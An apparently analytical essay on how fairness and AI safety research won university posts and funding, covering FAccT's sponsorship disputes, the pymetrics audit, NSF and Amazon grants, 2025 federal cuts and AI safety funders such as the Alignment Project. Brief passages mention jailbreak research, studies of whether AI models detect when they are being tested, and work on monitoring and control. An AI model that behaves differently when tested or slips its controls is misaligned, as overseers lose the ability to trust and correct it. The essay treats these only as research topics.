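*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) used a language model to compare syllabi from different types of university. One of the model's tasks was to report whether each course focused on equality, equity or justice. The researchers gave mathematical criteria as examples, such as demographic parity, under which a program must approve the same share of each group. A department needs someone with technical training to teach these criteria, but a machine learning professor could do it.

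Ethics courses seem to have created few permanent posts, probably because a professor usually teaches several courses a year, so a single ethics course doesn't justify hiring one. Departments can also ask a lecturer or a philosopher to teach it. Student demand led colleges to hire security professors, but no comparable demand is visible in fairness. Ethics teaching may still have helped a little, by giving a department chair one more reason to prefer a candidate who could teach the course.

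### What slowed hiring

A young researcher in a shared post can face two sets of expectations. Humanities and social science departments usually expect journal articles or books, so a FAccT paper may count fully with a candidate's computing colleagues but hardly at all with the others. FAccT helps by letting researchers publish their papers elsewhere, but they then have to satisfy journal reviewers as well.

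Carnegie Mellon avoided most of this problem by advertising only for associate and full professors. MIT likewise hired Hedden as a full professor. But few senior people know both subjects well, and hiring one leaves another university with a gap. Wisconsin's approach was to recruit several people into linked posts and let each unit run its own search. That should make tenure simpler, though a computer science department might undervalue a candidate's work with philosophers.

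Fairness also lacks a category in some of the measures that departments watch. CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their papers at selected conferences, has a category for security but none for fairness, so a FAccT paper does not help a department move up the ranking. Security has featured among the leading areas in Wills's hiring counts from the start, but fairness has not appeared among them. Departments that want fairness researchers may be asking for them under AI or human-computer interaction, which would hide the demand from other departments.

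More recently, uncertainty at federal funding agencies has affected faculty hiring across computing, according to the Computing Research Association's *Computing Research News* (2025). A field with few posts of its own has more to lose when departments cancel searches, because they can easily postpone hiring in an optional subject.

### What the conference's records can establish

A proper count of fairness professors would start with the conference's records. The 918 people whom Laufer and colleagues contacted for their survey include students, company researchers and people who helped with a single paper, but not authors whose papers the conference rejected. An unknown fraction of the 918 are professors, and a full count would add those who publish only elsewhere.

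The records are better for following movement because they give affiliations by year. Between the 2018 and 2019 lists, for example, Zachary Lipton's affiliation changed from the University of California, San Diego, to Carnegie Mellon, and Luke Stark's changed from Dartmouth to Microsoft. Someone could trace everyone on the early committees this way and look up their job titles. The records alone would not show whether a department had wanted a fairness researcher or had hired the person for another reason.

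In the survey by Laufer and colleagues, 75% of respondents claimed expertise in science or engineering and 39% in the humanities, social sciences or arts, with some choosing both. Few people responded, and those with an unusual mix of training may have been keener to answer. Still, the results fit the careers above, in which fairness researchers found work in statistics, business, communication and philosophy as well as computing.

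### New topics or new posts?

At least in computer science, researchers seem to have taken up fairness within existing posts more often than universities created posts for it. Friedler and Wilson work in general computer science departments, and Kearns, Roth and Kleinberg were established professors in other areas before they took up fairness. Even at MIT, with 25 new shared posts to fill, the two people whose work includes fairness also work on other subjects.

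The usual ways of counting researchers in a field don't show this distinction. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), a study of technology companies' links to universities, counted computer science professors with at least one paper on the ethics of AI. That count would include a professor with one such paper and fifty on computer vision.

Security has gone much further than fairness in forming its own academic units. Georgia Tech has a separate School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, and *Computing Celebrates 2025 Faculty Promotion and Tenure Cases* lists the school's own cases. The closest equivalent for fairness is probably Hardt's department, which belongs to a research institute, not a university.

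The claim is weaker outside computer science departments. Cornell's information science department hired Barocas to work on the ethics of machine learning, and it later recruited Koenecke, whose research includes fairness. Barocas, the department's first fairness researcher, has since taken another job and is now only an adjunct there, but Koenecke remains. Hardt left Berkeley for Germany, and three years later Berkeley hired Coston in a different department. Neither case proves that a university reserved a post for fairness, but both suggest that interest in the subject continued after the person who brought it took a job elsewhere.

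Most people in posts created for fairness are decades from retirement. The first test of whether these posts stay in fairness will probably come when a company or another university hires someone away, and a department such as Wisconsin's has to decide whether to advertise for fairness again.

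## Who paid for fairness research, and what did that dependence cost?

Universities already paid the salaries of most professors who took up fairness, so outside money went mainly to students, postdocs, research projects and the FAccT conference. In the United States, much of it came from the NSF, private foundations and technology companies. Some of those companies sold the kinds of systems that fairness researchers examine, and critics accused them of steering the field. Government money was also vulnerable because a new administration could withdraw it.

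### Twenty million dollars from the NSF and Amazon

In 2019 Amazon announced that it and the NSF would each commit up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. Henry Kautz, an NSF division director, gave the same total in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). The program made 21 awards in its first two rounds, according to Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon*, and NSF (2022) announced another 13, worth up to $9.5 million, bringing the total to 34.

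The program was small by the standards of computer security. The NSF's Cyber Trust program awarded $31 million in its first year. Adjusted for inflation, that is about twice what the NSF and Amazon planned to spend on fairness over three years. The $20 million doesn't include some fairness research that the NSF funded through its other programs.

The published amounts for single awards probably leave out Amazon's share. The first 11 awards on Amazon's list for 2022 add up to only $5.1 million, and the other two could hardly account for the remaining $4.4 million. NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* warns that the agency's published budgets exclude Amazon's contribution.

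Amazon got regular contact with the winners, though it had no part in choosing them. In its first call for proposals, NSF (2019) required every project to send someone to two meetings a year with people from government and industry, one in Washington and one in Seattle, Amazon's home city. NSF also told applicants about Amazon's separate research awards.

The NSF's conditions may have shaped the research more than Amazon did. The NSF offered $750,000 to $1.25 million per project for up to three years. It expected the lead investigator to have expertise in computer science and the project to show "computational innovation", so a lawyer or sociologist could join a team but would have had trouble leading one. The NSF also hoped the research would make people more willing to accept AI systems, an awkward aim for a researcher who thinks courts should stop using risk scores.

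Researchers disagreed about the program from the start. *Amazon's role in co-sponsoring research on fairness in AI draws mixed reaction* (The Star, 2019) reports that some welcomed the attention to their subject, while others saw a conflict of interest for anyone who might examine technology made by Amazon or its competitors. The later awards give some support to each side. Several concerned speech recognition, translation and computer vision, which are close to Amazon's products. But a Columbia University team won money to study discrimination in online advertising and pricing, and NSF (2021) describes a project that recruits crowds of people to look for bias in AI systems.

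In 2023 the NSF and NIST, the federal standards agency, also funded an institute for trustworthy AI led by the University of Maryland. The institute covers more than fairness, so its budget would be a poor measure of fairness funding.

### What the foundations paid for

The Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics and basic science, made the clearest long-term commitment. It gave 13 theoretical computer scientists a total of $2 million a year for four years from January 2021, with a possible extension to seven, according to the foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021). That is $8 million, or $14 million with the extension. An equal split would give each investigator about $154,000 a year.

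The group includes Jon Kleinberg and Aaron Roth. The foundation judges it partly by whether more students and postdocs in theoretical computer science start to study fairness, so it is paying to bring people into the subject. The group's director, Omer Reingold of Stanford, compared fairness to cryptography in the 1980s, when researchers had done much good work but still lacked many basic definitions.

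The collaboration held its fifth annual meeting in February 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* (2026). It has therefore continued past its first four years, and a seven-year term would end at the close of 2027. Security researchers spent years asking for stable funding of this kind, though this funding covers only theory.

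Other foundations supported the conference. Luminate gave it a core grant of $500,000 over three years, starting before the 2019 meeting in Atlanta. Organizers can generally spend core grants on running costs, which are hard to cover from research grants.

### How much of FAccT did companies pay for?

*FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) sets out the accounts for the 2022 meeting in Seoul. Sponsors gave $365,000, nearly half of the conference's cost. Companies provided 71% of the sponsorship money, including $75,000 each from DeepMind, Sony AI and Amazon. Among the foundations, Luminate gave $75,000, Sloan $20,000 and MacArthur $10,000.

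Registration fees brought in only $187,000. The organizers would have had to more than double the fees to replace the companies' $260,000, and some people would then have stayed away. The venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's fee cost $336,500. (Barocas and Hildebrandt give $386,500, but the items they list add up to $336,500.) The organizers spent another $270,000 on travel and accessibility grants, diversity scholarships and a community keynote, which would have been the obvious things to cut without sponsors.

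FAccT still relied on companies less than other computing conferences did. According to a review cited by Barocas and Hildebrandt, the NSF sponsored only five of the 25 leading computing conferences, typically giving $15,000 to $25,000 each time.

Company funding became more contentious after Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, in December 2020. Two months later, it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru. Academics called on universities and conferences to rethink their ties with Google, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*. FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Michael Ekstrand, one of the organizers, explained in VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* that sponsors had to fit the conference's strategic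 plan. Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), three groups that run events for AI researchers, also questioned whether they could keep taking Google's money.

But FAccT did accept money from DeepMind that year, as Princeton CITP's *Recommendations for introducing greater safeguards and transparency into CS conference funding* points out. Google and DeepMind have the same parent company, Alphabet.

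### How many professors had taken company money?

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure this in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. They searched the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for ties to 14 technology companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft. The table leaves out professors who had posted too little information online to be classified. "AI ethics" here refers to professors who published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

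| Professors | Had received company grants or awards | Had any financial tie to a company |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure covers anything from a large grant to a single internship or student fellowship decades ago. It also excludes 16 ethics professors who had published too little to classify, and would fall to 65% if none of them had any ties. Because of the same uncertainty, the share with company grants or awards could be anywhere from 39% to 71%.

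Companies had funded ethics professors no more often than AI professors in general. This may be simply because companies funded AI researchers and many ethics professors were AI researchers. The figures don't suggest that companies singled out their likely critics. The four universities are also among the richest in computing, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the results to all academics.

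"The Grey Hoodie Project" warns that professors who need grants will learn what technology companies like to fund and adjust their research, perhaps without noticing. It does not accuse the companies of deliberately corrupting anyone. It compares their funding with that of the tobacco industry, whose research council paid for plenty of good science but steered it away from the harm done by smoking. The paper admits the comparison is imperfect, partly because showing what a recommendation algorithm does to a society is much harder than pointing to a death from lung cancer.

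These percentages show how many professors companies could have influenced, but not whether the money changed anyone's research. Testing that would require comparing the papers of funded and unfunded professors. Fairness research has no comparable evidence yet, but in medicine, several reviews cited in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) found that company-funded drug trials tended to favor the sponsor.

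### An audit that the company paid for

Young and colleagues made the charge of corporate capture at FAccT itself, arguing that companies used the conference to look ethical while people harmed by algorithms had little say in it. Their main example was a paper from the previous year about pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants.

Applicants played twelve games, and a program compared their play with that of an employer's best current staff. The company promised that its programs met the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, under which each group's pass rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's. For example, if 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women must pass.

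In 2020 pymetrics paid Northeastern University for an audit by Christo Wilson, one of FAccT's early organizers, and three colleagues. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues) reported that the software did apply the rule. The auditors tried and failed to get a biased program past the test by feeding it manipulated data. They also found that nothing in the software prevented an employee from releasing an untested program. The company relied instead on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the auditors thought reasonable.

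Young and colleagues had several objections. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. FAccT did not then require authors to disclose their funding during review, so the reviewers may not have known who had paid. Wilson sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. The company later advertised its product as "independently audited", and Young and colleagues doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had been bad. They also disclosed a possible conflict of their own, a social relationship with the founder of a competing company.

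The auditors had anticipated some of this in their paper, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would end up working for nothing. The company paid the university, not the auditors personally, and it paid in full before seeing the findings. It did not know in advance which tests they would run. The auditors could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson also posted the contract, the budget and a lightly redacted final report that the auditors had written without the company.

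These safeguards are a fairly good answer to the suspicion that pymetrics bought a favorable result, but a weaker one to the complaint that it helped choose the questions. The auditors agreed not to challenge the four-fifths rule. They also agreed not to test combinations of race and sex, because the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law did not treat those combinations as protected categories. They did not examine whether the games predicted anything about job performance, because they did not feel qualified to judge that.

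The second restriction could hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Every racial group and both sexes pass at a 50% rate, so the program meets the rule, but Black women pass only two-thirds as often as white women. The agreed audit would not have covered this gap. An auditor working without the company's cooperation would have been free to check for it, but probably would not have had the company's code or data.

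### What the conference changed

FAccT's steering committee voted on its sponsors for 2022 and rejected Google and Meta, but the conference still took money from DeepMind, Amazon and Microsoft. Barocas and Hildebrandt conceded that such votes might exclude only companies that had recently been in the news. They also thought detailed criteria could cause more problems than they solved. At the time, 18 of the 72 committee members had ties to companies that often sponsored the conference, and Barocas now works at Microsoft.

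Barocas and Hildebrandt worried that sponsors could influence which questions researchers ask, gain unearned respectability or get an advantage in recruiting students, and that a conference that depends on their money might find it hard to refuse their demands. But they also defended company money as a kind of tax on the firms that contribute most to the problems. Relying on foundations instead would mean competing with civil society groups, which cannot easily turn to companies, and many foundations got their money from the technology industry or invest in it.

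Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, sponsors have no say over papers, speakers or committees, and their money goes into a common fund. For $75,000, a sponsor gets a large logo, thanks from the stage, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. If two steering committee members object to a sponsor, the committee votes, and rejecting the sponsor takes a majority.

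FAccT tightened its sponsorship rules in 2023. Its *Statement Regarding Sponsorship and Financial Support* barred sponsors from organizing parties or other events alongside that year's meeting. In October FAccT (2023) added guidance to its bylaws on how much one sponsor may give, and new disclosure requirements for committee members.

These rules cover only money given to the conference, so they would not have prevented the pymetrics arrangement, in which a company paid a university for research that later appeared at FAccT. The conference relies on disclosure for such arrangements, and from 2022 it published authors' funding sources with their papers. Young and colleagues wanted it to go further, with a registry of research funding across computing and many more activists on the program.

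### The federal cuts of 2025

President Trump took office in January 2025 promising to remove barriers to American leadership in AI, and soon revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. In April the NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including grants for work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation. The agency said efforts to broaden participation in science should create opportunities for all Americans and not favor some groups at the expense of others.

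Fairness research shares some vocabulary with diversity programs, though it is not one. One of the NSF's 2022 fairness projects aimed to "increase equity" in juvenile justice, and another aimed to make speech recognition more inclusive. An official looking for grants to cut could easily have picked these out by their titles, but would have been less likely to notice a project on "threshold-agnostic" optimization.

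It is unclear how many fairness grants the NSF terminated. Many awards from its program with Amazon were probably near their end anyway, since three-year projects that began in 2022 would have finished around 2025. The larger loss for fairness researchers may be the grants they can no longer expect to win, which don't appear in any list of terminations.

Scientists objected both to the cuts and to the idea that research on bias is political. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers defend the scientific consensus on bias and discrimination in AI* describes their concern about the scrutiny of federal funding and the pressure on universities. The government is right that elected officials may set research priorities, and the NSF's fairness program was also a choice of priorities. But that is a better argument for declining to award new grants than for ending existing ones, because once a grant is underway,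 professors have hired people and students have begun their theses.

Court rulings on the terminated grants were mixed. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore grants to University of California researchers while their lawsuit continued. In August, in a similar dispute over health research grants, the Supreme Court let the government stop paying for the time being and indicated that such claims probably belonged in a different court. So a fairness group at Berkeley might regain its grant while a similar group elsewhere did not.

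Submissions to FAccT were still rising in 2026, so the damage had not shown up there. But papers appear long after the grants that paid for them, and many of the conference's authors work outside the United States. The number of new doctoral students in fairness would be a better early sign, but no one counts them.

### What a permanent post protects

A tenured professor who loses a grant, even for criticizing the company that funded it, keeps the job and can go on teaching and writing about fairness. But American universities often pay professors for only nine months of the year, so a cancelled grant can still cost them their summer salary.

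Their students and staff have much less protection, as the security researcher Eugene Spafford found when he lost his DARPA grant. A department can sometimes give doctoral students teaching work, but postdocs and programmers usually have to leave when the money ends. Even a grant that runs its full three years is shorter than most doctorates, so professors need to win another before their students finish.

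Assistant professors have the same problem and also face a tenure review. At Florida State, for instance, the review considers both grants and successful work with graduate students. Someone who loses a grant in their third year may have less of both to show, and the university can then end the appointment even if no one objects to fairness research.

Tenure also protects a professor's job more than it protects research on the subject. Researchers who came to fairness from another field can return to that field if the money runs out. Those who stay may choose questions that cost less to study. A theorist needs little more than time and a few students, and may have the Simons Foundation's support. A study of how juvenile courts use risk scores needs staff, cooperation from officials and several years of access to records. If federal money stays scarce, fairness research, which many critics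 already thought was too mathematical, will probably become more so.

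## Which of the conditions that helped the two fields does AI safety have?

AI safety has professors willing to move into it, plenty of problems they can publish on, and far more private money than fairness research had. But most of its grants last three years or less, few departments seem to advertise posts for it, and the US government did not set up a large university program for it until 2026. Companies also own the most capable AI systems and employ many of the field's researchers, which was less of a problem for the other two fields.

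### Professors who can switch

Fairness grew largely because professors who already had posts took it up, and some professors are now doing the same with AI safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. The fund's first winners included Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi, all established professors at Stanford, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system with dangerous aims. The three are studying what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

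Other winners come from more distant fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who know things the rule-maker doesn't. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than you think the item is worth can't lower your price and may lose you the item, so bidding honestly is the best strategy. Someone overseeing an AI system also has to set rules without knowing everything the system has learned. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the economists' plan to study such rules, including what a system should remember and forget.

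Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest private funder of AI safety, wrote in 2025 that it had seen many researchers switch into the field. It didn't give a number, and a professor with one safety grant may return to other work when the money ends. But many more researchers could switch to AI safety now than could have switched to security around 2000, because computer science departments now want to hire in AI and machine learning more than in any other area.

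### Somewhere to publish

AI safety has no conference with the standing that FAccT has in fairness. Safety papers regularly appear at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to enter the field. For a young researcher, this may be better than a new specialist conference, because computer science departments already respect NeurIPS, and CSRankings counts its papers but not FAccT's. But reviewers at these conferences may know little about safety.

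Two newer conferences come closer to being AI safety's own venue. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), first held in 2023, brings together security and machine learning researchers. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and also draws people who work on policy. Both conferences are too new to have much of a record. SaTML will probably be easier to explain to a tenure committee, because IEEE also runs the oldest security symposium.

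Security conferences also publish some of the work. At the 2025 meeting of NDSS, one of the four leading security conferences, the security of machine learning and language models was the most common subject of submissions. In NDSS Symposium's *NDSS'25 Insights*, program co-chair Christina Pöpper notes that other subjects had higher acceptance rates and suggests that AI security attracts papers of mixed quality. She also links that year's sharp increase in submissions to the conference's upgrade in a Chinese ranking, so interest in AI explains only part of the increase.

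### Problems that fit in a paper

Doctoral students need problems that give results within a few years, and parts of AI safety offer them. Anyone with a downloadable model can look for wordings that make it answer questions it is meant to refuse, propose a defense, and publish an attack on someone else's defense. Security researchers have worked this way for decades.

The Alignment Project funds research on some less familiar problems. Five researchers at ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany will spend two years studying whether AI models can detect when they are being tested, according to the institute's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

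Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a method for training models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it makes few errors, but many different settings can do about equally well, and it is hard to predict which one today's methods will reach. Their method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers could in principle calculate how likely each kind of result is. Silverstein and Ganguli plan to test it at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training toward better-behaved models.

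The hardest questions in AI safety concern systems that don't exist yet. UK AISI warns that methods which work on today's models may fail on later ones. Fairness researchers could use ProPublica's data to check whether a risk score gave more false alarms for one group. But a safety researcher who shows that a monitoring method works on a small model has no data on the more capable model that people worry about. The result is still publishable, though it is uncertain how far it applies to the more capable model.

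AI safety has many papers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon wrote or co-wrote 646 English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024, and researchers at Tsinghua University in China wrote or co-wrote 588, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*. Numbers this high must come from a broad definition, and most of the articles probably have little to do with models that pursue the wrong aims.

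### Large sums and short grants

AI safety lacks stable grants, as computer security did around 2000. The NSF had a grant program for it, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. The program's solicitation, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set two proposal deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward the program. The NSF announced awards worth $10.9 million, about a third of what its Cyber Trust program gave security researchers in its first year. The NSF has since archived the AI safety program.

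The Alignment Project is larger but has been no steadier a source of funding. AISI raised £27 million for it from governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. When it announced the first grants in early 2026, AISI said applications for another round would open that summer. A later notice in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

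Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, chose its first 27 safety projects in February 2025, as it announced in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). Its 2026 call offered much larger grants, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences- Science of Trustworthy AI*.

| Program | Money | Size and length of grants | What came next |
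|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.9 million in announced awards | – | Archived |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 grants, each between £50,000 and £1 million | Similar round unlikely in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2025 | $10 million | 27 projects, about $370,000 each on average | New call in 2026: up to $5 million each for one to three years |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 call | About $40 million planned | From small sums for using AI models to the launch of new organizations | Closed in April 2025; other grants continue |

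Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects as a series of one-year gifts, which it expects to continue if the work goes well, according to *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026). Even a three-year grant is therefore less secure than it sounds. The foundation can adapt the terms for universities that must secure several years of money before they hire someone. Without adapted terms, a professor could have trouble promising a new doctoral student five years of support.

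These programs are unusually open to newcomers, something security lacked. Coefficient Giving invited applications from people who had "barely thought about" its research topics. The Alignment Project can assign an expert to advise people who are new to alignment. According to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, staff from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving have also presented their programs to professors there.

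Some other funding is harder for newcomers to get. The nonprofit FAR.AI distributes $12 million from Open Philanthropy to academics and independent researchers, but according to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by established experts.

Competition for grants is also severe. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applications, or about 7%, close to Cyber Trust's 8%. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that the institute's smaller program on protecting society from AI failures chose 20 projects from over 300 applications. Many rejected proposals may have been poor, but AISI has not published an estimate of how many were good enough to fund.

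### How much of the money reaches universities?

Private funding has grown very quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure seems plausible, since Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports giving over $1 billion across all causes that year.

Most of that $400 million did not go to technical research. The technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. In 2024, Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The two figures are probably based on different definitions, so actual growth may have been smaller than they suggest.

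The share of funding that goes to universities is much harder to establish. The NSF mainly funds universities, and Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research. But Schmidt's $10 million was under 2% of the roughly $550 million that the bulletin's funders gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave more than 70%, and its money also goes to independent research groups, policy work and training programs. If a tenth of its $400 million went to universities, they would receive $40 million, almost twice the announced awards from the NSF and Schmidt combined. The total therefore depends mostly on Coefficient Giving's university share, which nobody outside the organization seems to know.

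Individual grants give some idea of what professors receive. Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University, both in Canada, won $412,500 over two years, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). If they split it equally, each would receive about $103,000 per year. American security professors averaged $105,000 in total funding in 2001, when a dollar bought nearly twice as much, but Poupart and Ganapathi may well have other grants.

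Companies also pay for some university work. AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the University of Toronto among the grantees, alongside private firms and nonprofits.

AI safety's dependence on one funder is a weakness. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so if they changed their minds about funding AI safety, it would affect the whole field. The NSF could lose a safety program and still keep its other computing grants, but many safety organizations have no other funder of comparable size.

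### A government client

Military agencies supported security research because they needed secure computers. AI safety gained a similar client in June 2026, when DARPA and the NSF launched AI Forge, a program of university research for national security. The program began with three subjects, which DARPA took from the White House's AI Action Plan (DARPA, 2026): interpretability (understanding why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping it within limits), and robustness against deliberate attacks. It has since added a fourth, AI assurance.

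NSF argues that the government needs this research because companies have little commercial reason to do some of it. A company can still sell a chatbot that occasionally fails for unknown reasons, but a commander who relies on an AI system may want proof that it will stay within its orders.

AI Forge is more open than much of the early military work on security. Its projects have to qualify as fundamental research, a US government term for work that researchers can normally publish, and should release their results under permissive licenses. A professor could therefore use this work in a tenure case. Joining the forum commits a university to very little, however. In August 2026 the program had 129 participating institutions, according to AI Forge, but no active projects.

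The terms will not support many new research groups:

- A university may submit one proposal per cycle, so its professors must compete with each other first.
- An award lasts 12 months, with a cap of $1.5 million in the first cycle.
- The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project.
- Other foreign researchers need approval before they take part in the pitch for funding.

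DARPA expects to make several awards a year, some of $3 million or more, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA posts AI Forge Program RFI*. It plans a new call about every six months, which helps. But it also intends to revise the research challenges that often, so they might change ten times during a student's doctorate.

Britain has been a client for longer. Besides running the Alignment Project, it committed £59 million to a program called Safeguarded AI through its research agency ARIA, according to Transformer. Canada and Australia have joined the Alignment Project through their own AI safety institutes, and Canada's research program is paying for two projects at Amii, an institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026). These programs probably matter more to professors outside the United States than DARPA does.

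### Do students and employers want the training?

Employers want some people with this training. 80,000 Hours estimates that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. Some vacancies attract hundreds of applicants but only a few with the right skills, and those few often receive several offers. Students who already have the skills therefore have good prospects, but this doesn't show that there are jobs for thousands more.

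Security courses filled because many ordinary employers wanted graduates who could protect a network. AI safety, with a thousand people in the whole field, would not fill many courses. Demand might grow if banks and hospitals need staff to check the AI systems they use, but these employers could instead hire people with general training in machine learning or security.

In 2026 the NSF extended its Scholarship for Service program to cover AI as well as security. According to NSF, the program will support up to 25 projects a year, with up to $2.5 million for each scholarship project. If universities create AI security courses to qualify for this money, they will need people to teach them.

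For now, much of the training happens outside universities. Kairos and Constellation, which run research fellowships in AI safety, expect about 2,000 people to complete one in 2026. That is more people than earned computer science doctorates from CRA's departments in 2025. But a fellowship typically lasts a few months, so it is closer to a summer research project than to a doctorate. BlueDot Impact, which teaches short courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work in AI safety full time.

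Neither of the older fields had anything like AI safety's fellowship programs. Fellowships can introduce a student to a mentor and a research problem before the student applies for a doctorate, which makes a new professor's job easier. They can also lead straight to work at a company or nonprofit. One such program, MATS, has a placement at Coefficient Giving where fellows learn to make grants. We cannot tell whether universities gain or lose overall without figures on how many fellows later start doctorates.

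### How many professors and posts are there?

AI safety is weakest in faculty posts. For example, the University of Georgia's computer science department has advertised two tenure-track assistant professorships together, one in AI security and one in system security. The AI security post could suit a safety researcher who studies attacks on models. But "AI security" can also mean using AI to detect intruders, and the department could reasonably hire someone who does only that.

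There is no agreed count of AI safety professors, because the number depends heavily on who counts as one. A fairly narrow definition would include only professors with a grant from the Alignment Project's first round or Schmidt's first program, which together funded 87 projects. Six safety projects with named professors, at Stanford, Ohio State, Waterloo and Carleton, and Yale and MIT, average two professors each. At that average, if between half and all of the 87 projects are at universities, roughly 90 to 170 professors in several countries would meet the definition.

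This is a rough guess at best. It leaves out professors funded by other sources, and some projects may share a professor, as the two at Stanford do. Many of the professors it includes probably work mostly on other subjects. For comparison, 23 leading American universities had between 69 and 92 security professors in 2001.

Under the broader definition, Carnegie Mellon has 646 articles, or about 108 a year. If each professor involved contributed to five of them a year, Carnegie Mellon alone would have more than 20 AI safety professors, though many of them probably don't think of themselves that way.

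### Models, computing power and pay

Security researchers once struggled to get records of real attacks, and safety researchers have a similar problem with AI models. A company may sell access to its best model over the internet, which lets a professor send it questions and read the answers. The professor can then test whether the model gives dangerous advice, but studying the computations inside it requires the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

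Academics can study the weights of models that anyone may download. But their results may not hold for a company's most capable system, especially if the company has not released it. Academics usually cannot check whether they do, although the company's staff can.

Some funders are trying to narrow this gap. The Alignment Project offers cloud computing and credits for using companies' models. AI Forge aims to combine university researchers with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise", and it sets no fixed limit on the computing a project can request. In its first cycle, however, it provides models and computing through the cloud, and applicants must estimate the credits they will need. The terms don't promise access to the weights of unreleased models.

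AI companies also compete for researchers. They can pay some employees millions of dollars, as 80,000 Hours points out, which no university or nonprofit can match. AISI competes for researchers too, and has over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Researchers there can study those models without having to raise grant money or teach.

Higher pay in industry does not necessarily leave departments short of faculty. CSET's *AI Faculty Shortages*, an earlier analysis from a Georgetown University research center, found little evidence that departures to industry had distorted the academic job market for AI. More new doctoral graduates were choosing companies, but many still wanted academic careers. CRA's figures for 2025 are consistent with that finding, since few departing computing professors went to industry. AI safety may be worse off than computing as a whole, because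 a professor who moves to a leading AI company gets better access to the systems they study as well as a higher salary.

### Is much of it already computer security?

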